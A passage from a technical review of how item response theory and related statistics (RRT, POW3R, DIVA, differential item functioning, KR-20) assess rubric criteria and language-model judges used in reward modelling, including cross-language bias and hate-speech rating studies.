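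Estimating discriminations made the clearest difference when the verdicts contained errors. Yazdani and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts on each response and criterion, flipped some of these majority verdicts at random, and counted how many pairs of responses a reward still ranked in the original order. When the errors were spread over all verdicts, RRT with estimated discriminations preserved the order of more pairs than the weighted sum, by 1.2 points at the lowest level of corruption (2.5%) and 2.0 points at the highest (10%). With discriminations fixed at 1, RRT's margins over the weighted sum were 0.6 and 1.3 points. Estimated discriminations also did better at every level when the errors fell only on verdicts where the three judgments had split.

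Errors in judging a criterion weaken its link with the rest of the rubric, which lowers its estimated discrimination and so its influence on the reward. This adjustment helps most when the errors are concentrated in some of the criteria. RRT recovered the error-free training signal better than a plain count of passes when errors affected 30% of the criteria, but the plain count did better when errors were spread evenly over all criteria or when the judge was lenient towards longer responses.

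The corruption tests have two limitations. They used rubric parameters fitted directly to verdicts on 48 stored responses per prompt, whereas a training group has eight. The corruption was also heavier than the judge's ordinary inconsistency, since single verdicts differed from the majority of three only 1.27% of the time.

The same stored responses were also used to test whether verdicts are independent once quality is known, as the model assumes. The fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Among pairs with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% still showed dependence, compared with 10% to 12% in simulated data that satisfied the assumption. Pairs with dissimilar wording showed about as much remaining dependence as the simulated data. Near-duplicate criteria therefore cause much of the excess dependence, and a developer could merge them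 before fitting.

A single quality may account for most of the dependence between criteria, but that dependence was weak. The average correlation between two criteria was between 0.04 and 0.12, depending on the dataset. When the researchers split each rubric at random and ranked the same responses with each half, the two RRT rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.25 to 0.28. Rankings based on the weighted sum agreed no more closely on any dataset.

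### Unanimous verdicts during training

Many criteria have little or no influence on a given training step. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. In a weighted sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average. Under RRT, the criterion can still slightly change the gaps between responses, because the quality estimate is not a simple sum.

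Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, distinguish criteria that every response passes from criteria that every response fails. They tested two models on 1,300 prompts drawn from HealthBench and their own set of questions about images. The first kind made up 17% to 26% of the criteria, and the second made up 20% to 33%. Together they held 45% to 51% of the weight in the reward. Human-assigned weights had almost no correlation with how much the verdicts varied, so a criterion's importance was a poor guide to whether the model could currently learn from it.

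POW3R multiplies each criterion's human weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor depends on the standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts relative to that of other criteria in its category, such as accuracy or style. POW3R adjusts the factor gradually after each pass through the data. A criterion with unanimous verdicts therefore keeps at least two-thirds of its original weight before POW3R rescales the category's weights, and it can regain influence if violations appear.

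*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called DIVA. As Yazdani and colleagues describe it for pass/fail verdicts, each weight is the variance of the verdicts plus a small constant, so DIVA ignores human weights and nearly ignores any criterion with unanimous verdicts. ENCORE does nearly the reverse, giving the most weight to rules whose scores vary least.

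A hypothetical group of eight responses shows how this affects a rare violation. All eight avoid threats, seven protect personal data and four suggest a lawful alternative. The three criteria belong to the same category and have equal human weights. The values in the POW3R column assume that the same verdicts recur until POW3R's factors stop changing.

| Criterion | Pass rate | Weighted sum | POW3R | DIVA |
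|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no threats | 8 of 8 | 33% | 21% | 0% |
| Reveals no personal data | 7 of 8 | 33% | 35% | 30% |
| Suggests a lawful alternative | 4 of 8 | 33% | 44% | 70% |

The weighted sum gives the same score to a response that leaks personal data but suggests an alternative and one that protects the data but suggests nothing. POW3R and DIVA both score the leaking response higher. If the two criteria had equal discriminations, RRT would score the protective response higher, because it penalizes failure more on the easier criterion, which here is privacy. A developer using POW3R could keep the leaking response from scoring higher by giving privacy a larger human weight, but DIVA has no such setting.

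The reweighting also affects training less than one would expect from the shares. If a rubric has a single category, moving weight from a unanimous criterion to the varying ones in proportion to their existing weights multiplies every difference in reward by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The remaining effect is to shift weight towards the criteria that split the group most evenly and, in rubrics with several categories, between categories. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widened the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%, but they measured the spread before that division.

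POW3R nevertheless improved training. It was best in 24 of 30 comparisons, with each result averaged over three runs. Its main scores beat the weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points across six combinations of model and dataset. Part of that gain came from POW3R giving every category equal weight. Its lead over a reward with equally weighted categories and fixed weights was 0.8 to 2.2 points.

Cook and colleagues report that DIVA improved a Qwen3-8B model's win rate by 11.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. In the RRT experiments, POW3R met 74.3% of criteria, about halfway between the weighted sum and RRT. DIVA's weighted score was 73.1, below the plain weighted sum's 73.8.

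Judge errors make a criterion look more useful under both methods, as they do under any measure based on variation. Yazdani and colleagues randomly corrupted verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measured how closely each method's training signal matched the signal from a plain count of the correct verdicts. A score of 100 is a perfect match. The table shows the results at a corruption level of 20%.

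| Dataset | Plain count of passes | POW3R | DIVA | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 49.7 | 44.1 | 38.8 | 55.7 |
| Science | 43.4 | 38.8 | 32.5 | 50.4 |
| RaR Science | 35.3 | 27.1 | 23.6 | 39.5 |
| RubricBench | 36.1 | 32.8 | 25.7 | 39.1 |

DIVA, which relies most on variance, fell furthest below a plain count of passes on every dataset, and POW3R also did worse than the count. RRT did best because it measures whether a criterion's verdicts agree with the others, not just whether they vary. When the verdicts are correct, the plain count matches the target by definition, while RRT scored 96 to 99. RRT's advantage here therefore depends on the judge making concentrated errors.

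### Filtering by agreement and selecting by information

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to evaluation instead of training. The goal is a short list of criteria that ranks AI systems reliably. Most of the paper's tables have 6 to 15 rows, each representing an AI system that answers financial, medical or general questions. In a legal dataset, the rows are 1,314 individual outputs.

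Their first step removes criteria that judges cannot apply consistently. An earlier benchmark, FinResearchBench II, had kept a criterion only if all judges agreed on every system. If each of $K$ judges errs independently with probability $\varepsilon$, a criterion survives that test across $M$ systems with probability

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\big]^M$$

With three judges and ten systems, the rule kept about 25% of the benchmark's criteria, which corresponds to an error rate of 4.5%. At that error rate, it would keep only 0.4% with 40 systems. The rule removes more criteria as systems are added, even though the criteria stay the same.

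CalibratedRubric instead estimates how often the judges agree unanimously about a criterion. If they agree on $n$ of $N$ responses, the estimate is $(n+1)/(N+2)$. The strictest setting keeps criteria that score at least 0.80, so it keeps a criterion with agreement on 11 of 12 responses (0.86) but drops one with agreement on 10 of 12 (0.79).

On the legal dataset, this filter raised agreement with human gold labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. On two financial datasets, agreement rose from 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.97, but language models produced the gold labels, so these gains are little evidence of agreement with people. The filter also discarded more than half of the criteria in each financial dataset. It brought no gain with only two judges.

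Even on the legal data, a criterion's agreement score correlated at just 0.127 with how well its verdicts matched the human labels. The judges passed 56% to 63% of the items, while the humans passed 47%. A filter based on agreement cannot remove leniency that all the judges share. It would also favour safety criteria that almost every response plainly satisfies over those that require judgment about borderline harm.

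The second step selects criteria one at a time by item information, discounting information at quality levels that the chosen criteria already cover well. On financial tasks that ask for a recommendation, 49 criteria chosen this way reproduced the ranking of 15 systems with a correlation of 0.95, whereas random selection needed 131. On financial tasks about evidence, the figures were 28 and 51. The discounting improved very little on simply taking the most informative criteria.

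These savings don't show that discrimination was useful. In five of the six datasets, the model with equal discriminations did better on both standard measures of fit, and on the legal data the two measures favored different models. Chen and colleagues conclude that, with few systems, the defensible gains come from matching difficulty to the systems and covering the range of quality, not from recovering each criterion's discrimination. When discriminations are equal, the most informative criteria are roughly those that half the systems pass, so a criterion banning threats would not be among them if every system passed it.

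For safety-critical tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest instead choosing the criteria that minimise the expected harm from undetected violations. This would favour a criterion that detects a rare but serious violation over a style criterion with evenly split results. They could not test this approach because none of their benchmarks records how harmful each violation is.

### Criteria on a common scale

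*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* shows how difficulty can be useful when discriminations are nearly equal. A language model first compares search results within each query, which ranks them finely but produces scores that aren't comparable across queries. The language model then answers the same five yes/no questions about every result, and a two-parameter model uses the answers to shift and stretch each query's scores onto a shared scale.

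Because the questions never change, the model could be fitted to 486,750 answers from one collection of benchmarks. Four of the five discriminations fell between 0.94 and 1.17, and the fifth was 0.69. Difficulties ranged from -2.57 for being on topic to 4.12 for treating the topic in depth. Parameters fitted on the other datasets predicted the answers on a held-out dataset with 61% less error, measured by cross-entropy, than each criterion's pass rate did.

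Calibration also raised the correlation between each query's average score and the average grade human annotators gave it, from 0.538 to 0.795. It cannot change the order of documents within a query, so the whole improvement comes from putting queries on a common scale. GRPO subtracts each prompt's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the same adjustment would have no effect in GRPO training. The adjustment could still help a developer set one pass mark for responses to many prompts.

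None of these five studies uses a safety rubric. RubricBench comes closest because it includes some safety comparisons, but Yazdani and colleagues report only overall results for it. The search rubric is easier to model than most safety rubrics would be, because its questions are successively stricter tests of the same thing. A document that treats a topic in depth will almost always be on topic, but a response that avoids threats may still reveal someone's address.

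## Differential item functioning

The statistics so far treat all verdicts as coming from one population. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* had to assume that each question is equally hard for every query in order to put all queries' search results on a common scale. That assumption is riskier in a safety rubric, because a judge might apply "contains no threats" more strictly to English responses than to Swahili ones, or excuse a remark in a long answer that it would fail in a short one.

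### Equal quality, unequal pass rates

A criterion shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when two groups of responses pass it at different rates even though the responses are equally good. If $X_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $z$ is latent quality, DIF means that for at least some values of $z$

$$P(X_j = 1 \mid z, R) \neq P(X_j = 1 \mid z, F)$$

Here $R$ is the reference group and $F$ is the focal group, usually the one that the analyst suspects is at a disadvantage.

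Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from *impact*, which is the overall difference between groups. Suppose good responses pass a criterion 80% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time, in both English and Swahili. If 150 of 200 English responses are good but only 50 of 200 Swahili responses are, the pass rates are 70% and 50%. The criterion has an impact of 20 points but no DIF, because the whole gap comes from the difference in response quality.

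The obvious way to group responses for safety criteria is by language. Topic also matters, because a criterion about personal data is harder to meet in an answer about customer records than in one about poetry. The model family that wrote the response matters if a judge gives higher scores to text like its own, and length matters if the judge scores long answers less strictly. The people mentioned matter if the judge penalises an insult to one group but not to another.

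DIF affects training most directly when the responses that the algorithm compares belong to different groups. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, which usually share a language and a topic, so if a criterion is harder for all of them, much of the effect cancels out. Their lengths vary, however, so a criterion that is easier for long answers would train the chatbot to write longer answers. DIF by language matters more when a developer compares models or sets one pass mark for all users.

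The groups must also be defined by something other than the verdicts. Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, gave 45 students a test written by GPT-4o, split them at the median of their estimated ability, and checked whether the two halves answered each question differently at equal ability. The analysis flagged two questions, one with an odds ratio of about $10^{33}$. Because the groups were defined by ability, the effect of group can't be separated from the effect of ability, so such a flag shows at most that the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

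### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds is a straight line in quality:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(z-b)$$

In *uniform* DIF, the two groups have the same discrimination $a$ but different difficulties $b$. Their lines are parallel, and the gap between them is $a(b_F - b_R)$ at every level of quality. In *non-uniform* DIF, the discriminations differ, so the gap changes with quality and may reverse.

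A judge that is simply stricter in Swahili would produce uniform DIF, but one that reads Swahili poorly would probably produce non-uniform DIF, because its verdicts would depend less on what the response contains. Compared with English responses of equal quality, poor Swahili responses would then pass more often and good ones less often.

### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Nobody can observe quality, so the analyst needs a substitute for it. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) reports that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large US testing organisation, commonly matches people on their total test score. With a rubric, the analyst sorts responses into strata by the number of criteria they pass and compares the two groups only within each stratum.

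This total normally includes the criterion being tested, which the corrected item-total correlation leaves out. Under the Rasch model, the estimate of quality depends only on the full number of passes, so two groups with the same total should pass each criterion equally often if no criterion has DIF.

In an invented example, a judge applies one criterion to 100 English and 100 Swahili responses in each of two strata.

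| Stratum | Language | Pass | Fail | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total | English | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Low total | Swahili | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |
| High total | English | 80 | 20 | 4.00 |
| High total | Swahili | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |

The odds ratio between English and Swahili is 2.00 in the low stratum and 2.67 in the high one. The *Mantel-Haenszel* method combines them into a single figure. Let $R_k^+$ and $R_k^-$ be the numbers of English passes and fails in stratum $k$, $F_k^+$ and $F_k^-$ the Swahili ones, and $n_k$ the number of responses in the stratum. The common odds ratio is

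$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k R_k^+ F_k^- / n_k}{\sum_k R_k^- F_k^+ / n_k} = \frac{40 \cdot 75/200 + 80 \cdot 40/200}{60 \cdot 25/200 + 20 \cdot 60/200} = \frac{31}{13.5} \approx 2.30$$

At the same total score, an English response has 2.3 times the odds of passing the criterion. ETS converts this odds ratio, $\alpha$, to its *delta* scale by computing $-2.35 \ln \alpha$, which gives -1.95 here. A negative value means the criterion is harder for the focal group.

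Zieky sorts items into three classes by the size of their differential functioning. Class A items have a delta value that is below 1.0 in absolute size or not significantly different from zero. Class C items have an absolute delta value that is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. All other items are in class B. Delta values of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89.

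The effect in the example is large enough for class C, but its significance is borderline. With 400 responses, the standard error is about 0.52, so 1.95 lies 1.8 standard errors above 1.0. That difference is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. Winsteps' *DIF*, a help page for Rasch software, gives the two-sided version, which would put the criterion in class B.

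The other statistics would not reveal a problem with this criterion. Its overall pass rate is 51%, so its entropy is close to the maximum. The correlation between its verdicts and the stratum is 0.38, above the usual cut-off for an item-total correlation.

Rare violations are harder to test for DIF. Suppose a judge fails 1% of English responses and 2% of equally good Swahili ones. The gap is one percentage point, but on the delta scale it is 1.65, large enough for class C. An analyst would need about 2,400 responses in each language for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Maeda and Lu (2025) say in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* that even ordinary exam questions require at least hundreds of test-takers per group, if not thousands.

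Testing many criteria also produces false alarms. Checking ten criteria across five groupings takes 50 tests, and at the 5% level chance alone would flag two or three. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of the Mantel-Haenszel method, warns that when close to 5% of a test's items are flagged, many of the flags could be errors.

### The logistic-regression test

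Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. With $T$ for the total score and $G$ equal to 1 for Swahili and 0 for English, the analyst fits

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 TG$$

If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ measures uniform DIF. If $\beta_3$ is nonzero, the gap between the groups changes with the total, which is non-uniform DIF.

In the example above, with the low stratum coded as 0 and the high one as 1, $\beta_3$ is -0.29 with a standard error of 0.45, so the difference between the two odds ratios could easily be due to chance. Without the last term, $\beta_2$ is -0.83, which matches the Mantel-Haenszel result in magnitude because $\ln 2.30$ is 0.83.

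Suppose that 30 English and 50 Swahili responses pass in the low stratum, and 80 English and 60 Swahili responses pass in the high one. Neither the overall pass rates nor the Mantel-Haenszel method would detect a difference, because both languages pass 55% of the time and the opposite gaps in the two strata cancel to give an odds ratio of exactly 1.00. But $\beta_3$ is -1.83, more than four standard errors from zero. A judge that reads Swahili poorly would be likely to produce this pattern.

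Regression also accepts a continuous variable such as length, so the analyst doesn't have to divide responses into "long" and "short". For graded verdicts, Maeda and Lu use the difference in average scores between matched groups. They weight each stratum by the focal group's share of it and divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores. Statistically significant values count as intermediate DIF from 0.17 and as large DIF from 0.25.

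### Biased totals and anchor criteria

Matching on the total score works only if the total is fair. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal difficulty and discrimination, and the judge is stricter on all of them in Swahili by 0.8 on the log-odds scale. A Swahili response must then be better than an English one to reach the same total. Matching pairs it with a worse English response, which exactly cancels the judge's strictness, so no criterion shows DIF even though the judge treats every Swahili response unfairly.

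Partial bias can instead make the test flag a fair criterion, because the test measures each criterion's shift roughly relative to the average shift. If nine of the ten criteria are harder in Swahili by 0.8, the average shift is 0.72. The nine biased criteria each seem harder by only 0.08, which is negligible. The one fair criterion seems easier in Swahili by 0.72, or 1.7 on the delta scale, and may end up in class C.

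ETS reduces this problem by running the analysis twice. Zieky explains that the first run identifies items with elevated DIF, and the second matches people on a total score that excludes those items. With nine biased criteria and one fair one, this procedure would remove the fair one. *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) found by simulation that such refinement does not always make the results more accurate.

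The alternative is to match on *anchor* criteria, which the analyst has reason to think work the same way in both groups. The reason has to come from outside the table. For example, fluent speakers might have confirmed the judge's verdicts in both languages, or the criterion might be one that a simple program can check, such as whether a response contains a phone number. The anchors also have to measure the same quality as the other criteria, or matching on them will achieve little.

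Translating responses is another way to get comparable groups. A response and its translation should have the same quality unless the translator changed it. The analyst can have the judge score both versions, then count how many responses pass only in English and how many pass only in Swahili. This count would reveal a judge that is stricter in Swahili on every criterion, but matching on the total would not. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) similarly pairs language models' answers to Chinese and English questionnaires. It does not call the resulting shifts conventional DIF, because the analysis does not adjust for an underlying trait.

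### Nine language models as raters of hate speech

The most detailed related evidence concerns judges of hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items. The items range from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide, and include a direct question about whether it is hate speech. Nine language models then answered the same items.

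The study uses a *many-facet Rasch model*, which adds the rater to the usual terms for the thing rated and the item. When rater $j$ scores comment $n$ on item $i$, the model describes the choice between answer $k$ and the next lower answer:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = h_n - b_i - s_j - t_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the chance of answer $k$, $h_n$ is how hateful the comment is, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $s_j$ is the rater's *severity*, and $t_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$. A more severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful, which is the reverse of what the name suggests. One extra unit of severity divides the odds of the more hateful answer by 2.7.

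Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at the values calculated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily.

Next they added a term for each combination of item and model, to see whether a model's severity changed from item to item. This is a form of DIF that compares people with a particular model. The data were 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant. Every model flagged "hate speech" more readily than its overall severity predicted. The models were generally more reluctant than expected to flag the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

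One comment told an immigrant, in profane terms, to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the language models. Both groups rated another comment, about violence against disabled people, as violent, but 75% of people and 11% of models labelled it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models apply the severe items more literally than people do, and the general label more broadly.

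If a safety judge behaved like this, it would fail too many responses on "contains no hate speech" and too few on "does not dehumanise anyone". This might be hard to see in the overall scores. Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' ratings alone. Its ranking of 5,990 comments correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking, even though the severe items lay much further apart than on the human scale. But *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 summaries and found a correlation of only 0.37 between the summary qualities estimated from human ratings and those estimated from language models' ratings.

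Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether the models treated comments differently depending on the group targeted. Using the 5,990 comments, they replaced the item term with a separate term for each combination of model and target group. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, as did most models for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The less capable models flagged comments about Black people more readily than expected, while the more capable ones generally flagged them less readily.

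The result for target groups is evidence about the raters, not about any one criterion. The added term shifts a model's severity on all ten items together, so it cannot show, for example, that "dehumanises" works differently for Muslims than for gay people. Psychometricians call this *differential rater functioning*. Finding DIF in one criterion would require a separate term for each pairing of item and target group. Because the human ratings are the reference, a significant term shows that a model and the human raters differ, but not which of them is biased.

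Chance accounts for only a small part of these counts. The paper's figures mark terms as significant at $p < 0.1$. At this lenient threshold, chance alone would make about 9 of the 90 item terms and 13 of the 126 target-group terms significant.

Item order also affected the models' answers. When the list began with the genocide item instead of the sentiment item, most models became less likely to flag comments. The effect was significant for the four least capable models, and the largest shift cut the odds of a more hateful answer by almost half. A judge that reads a whole safety rubric in one call could also be sensitive to item order.

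### Evidence from translated questions and responses

Studies of language DIF have mostly examined test questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks, MGSM (school maths in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (general knowledge in seven). The study fitted a Rasch model in each language, used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, and tested whether the other questions were harder or easier than in English.

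| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty (log-odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Among flagged questions on both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

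The percentages exclude the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If no anchor has DIF, the shares of all questions with DIF fall to about 36% and 24%. The anchors also come from the same data as the test, so a shift common to all questions would look like a difference in the models' ability. The test covers only uniform DIF, because discrimination varied too much between languages to provide anchors. On MGSM, agreement between languages in how questions ranked was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1.

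These rates don't apply to rubrics. Translating a benchmark changes its questions, but a developer can keep a criterion in English and have the judge apply it to responses in any language. DIF would then come from how the judge reads the response, or from the response itself. The models in the study also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better in Swahili.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) uses questions closer to those in a safety rubric. Six judges answered six yes/no questions about 356 responses in English and in machine translations into five languages. Consistency across languages depended on the criterion. On requests for advice in areas such as finance, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts across languages had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83 on whether the response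 gave warnings, but 0.19 on cultural sensitivity. In one case, Gemini passed an English response as safe but failed its Hindi translation for lacking warnings, although the English response lacked them too.

Low agreement does not establish DIF, because it doesn't show whether the judge is stricter in one language. Agreement would be low both for a judge that is always stricter in Hindi and for one whose verdicts vary at random. Counting how many responses failed each criterion only in Hindi and how many failed it only in English could distinguish the two cases, using the same verdicts.

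### The missing study of safety reward models

No one appears to have published a DIF test of the criteria in a safety reward model. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply item response theory to judges' ratings. They suggest that future work use DIF to study whether judges favour their own output, longer answers or answers in a certain position. Li and colleagues' ten reused rules would suit a first test, with responses grouped by length.

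In the closest existing work, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different developers do equally well on a prompt from the HarmBench benchmark when the models have the same overall tendency to refuse. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of estimated refusal ability. Because they had so few models, they set the threshold for flagging a prompt by simulating 5,000 tables without DIF.

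Models from different developers with the same overall score performed differently on a handful of prompts. Most of these differences disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models on narrower scores, such as those for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, or requests to reproduce copyrighted text. For example, if one developer were unusually strict about copyright, its models would do better on copyright prompts than other models with the same overall score, and the difference would disappear after matching on the copyright score alone. Stewart and colleagues note that their result fits this kind of explanation but does not rule out real differences between developers in particular areas.

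### Bias or a different demand

Zieky describes the same problem in a maths test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching students on total score mainly matches them on algebra, so fair geometry questions can show high DIF if one group knows more geometry.

A small extension of the model shows why. Suppose a verdict depends on the shared quality $z$ and on a second property $w$:

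$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a_1 z + a_2 w - d$$

If two groups have equal $z$ but differ in $w$ by $\Delta w$, the criterion shows DIF of size $a_2\,\Delta w$. Whether that is bias depends on what $w$ is. If $w$ is care with personal data and the criterion is about privacy, the DIF reflects a real difference in what the developer wanted to measure. If $w$ is how closely the response resembles the judge's own style, the criterion is biased.

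Whether a question is fair also depends on the purpose of the assessment. In another of Zieky's examples, women taking a nursing exam may find a question on breast cancer easier than equally able men do. The question is fair if every nurse should know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

Maeda and Lu found signs that real differences are common. They trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 school exam questions and identified the words behind its predictions. Many of the words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had deliberately included. Maeda and Lu suggest this may be why reviewers often find nothing wrong with flagged questions.

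Safety criteria can require more of a response in one language than in another. For example, "Addresses the user respectfully" is harder to meet in German than in English because German has formal and informal words for "you". A German response could fail for using the informal word even if it is otherwise as good as an English response that passes. Rewriting the criterion to remove the DIF would also remove a requirement that German speakers may care about.

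A developer can investigate a gap by having fluent speakers apply the criterion to the same responses. In the worked example, the judge passed 25 and 60 of the Swahili responses in the two strata. If Swahili speakers pass about the same ones, the Swahili responses fail the criterion more often than the English ones. If they pass about 40 and 80 and agree with the judge on the English responses, the judge is too strict in Swahili.

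## Separating a weak criterion from an unreliable judge

In the Swahili example, the statistics could flag a criterion, but fluent speakers had to determine whether the responses or the judge caused the gap. Entropy, item-total correlations and discrimination values don't identify the cause either. A low item-total correlation may mean that the criterion has little to do with quality, that its wording is vague, that the judge makes mistakes, or that the responses are too similar for any criterion to separate them.

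### Four explanations for the same verdicts

Suppose the rest of a rubric sorts 100 responses into 50 stronger and 50 weaker ones. On another criterion, the judge passes 30 of the stronger responses and 20 of the weaker ones, so its verdicts correlate with the sorting at 0.20. At least four situations would produce these numbers.

| Explanation | Stronger and weaker responses that really meet the criterion | What the judge does |
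|---|---|---|
| Weak criterion | 30 and 20 | Judges correctly |
| Unreliable judge | 50 and 0 | Gets 40% of verdicts wrong at random |
| Vague wording | 50 and 0, in the sense the developer intended | Consistently applies another sense, which 30 and 20 responses meet |
| Similar responses | 30 and 20 | Judges correctly, but the two groups barely differ in quality |

A short formula shows why nobody can tell a weak criterion from an unreliable judge here. Let $f$ be the share of violations that the judge wrongly passes, and $r$ the share of compliant responses that it wrongly fails. If these errors don't depend on anything else about the response, then

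$$\text{observed gap in pass rates} = (1 - f - r) \times \text{true gap}$$

With a weak criterion, the true gap is 20 points and the multiplier is 1. With an unreliable judge, the true gap is 100 points and the multiplier is 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2. The verdicts show only the product of the gap and the multiplier, which is 20 points in both cases.

Similar responses can also make a discriminating criterion look weak. In the two-parameter model, the chance of passing depends on $a(z-b)$, where $a$ is the criterion's discrimination and $z$ is the response's quality. When $b = 0$, a criterion with a discrimination of 0.4 has pass rates of 60% and 40% for responses at qualities of 1 and -1. A criterion with a discrimination of 2 has the same pass rates for responses at 0.2 and -0.2. For responses at 1 and -1, its pass rates would be 88% and 12%, and the correlation would be 0.76.

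Vague wording can divide careful human graders too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai law exam on which three examiners and three language models agreed about which citation a candidate had left out but disagreed about the mark, because the marking rules didn't cover such an answer. One examiner read the rules strictly on all three disputed answers of this kind, the other two read them generously, and the models' marks fell in between. Replacing the graders would not have fixed this, since each applied a defensible reading consistently.

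### KR-20 and the range of responses

Statistics for a whole rubric have the same weakness. The Kuder-Richardson formula 20, or *KR-20*, estimates how reliably a set of pass/fail questions ranks the people who take a test. For $K$ criteria, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the pass rate on criterion $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the number of criteria that each response passes. If the criteria are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the criteria's own variances, and KR-20 is 0. If every response passes all the criteria or fails all of them, KR-20 is 1.

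KR-20 does not measure how accurate the judge is. Zhu tested this on the science answers built from known facts, for which the right verdicts were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong on 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free gold verdicts. The gold totals had a variance of about 4.67 and the variances of the ten criteria added up to about 2.47, so the formula gives $\frac{10}{9}(1 - 2.47/4.67)$, or 0.52, from the gold verdicts alone.

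The close match between the two coefficients is partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. Claude's errors tended to occur together in the same responses, and several undeserved passes make a response look better than it is, which pushed the coefficient back up. With only 13 questions in the data, the true difference between the coefficients could be as large as 0.07 in either direction.

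Zhu then simulated sets of 210 responses to see what affects KR-20. Each simulated response had its own chance of containing any given fact, drawn from an interval centred on 50%. With an interval width of 0, all responses have the same chance, and with a width of 0.8, the chances range from 10% to 90%.

| Width of the interval | No judge errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
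| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | -0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At Claude's error rate, the choice of responses alone moves KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that errs 10% of the time on a moderately varied set gets almost the same KR-20 as one that errs 20% of the time on a more varied set. When the things being measured differ little, reliability falls even if the measurements are just as accurate. Psychometricians call this *range restriction*.

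Reinforcement learning restricts the range severely, because the responses in a group come from one model answering one prompt. This may partly explain why two random halves of a rubric ranked the same responses so differently in Yazdani and colleagues' experiments. A developer who saw that result might blame the judge or the criteria when the cause was simply that the responses differed little.

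### Checking a statistic against gold labels

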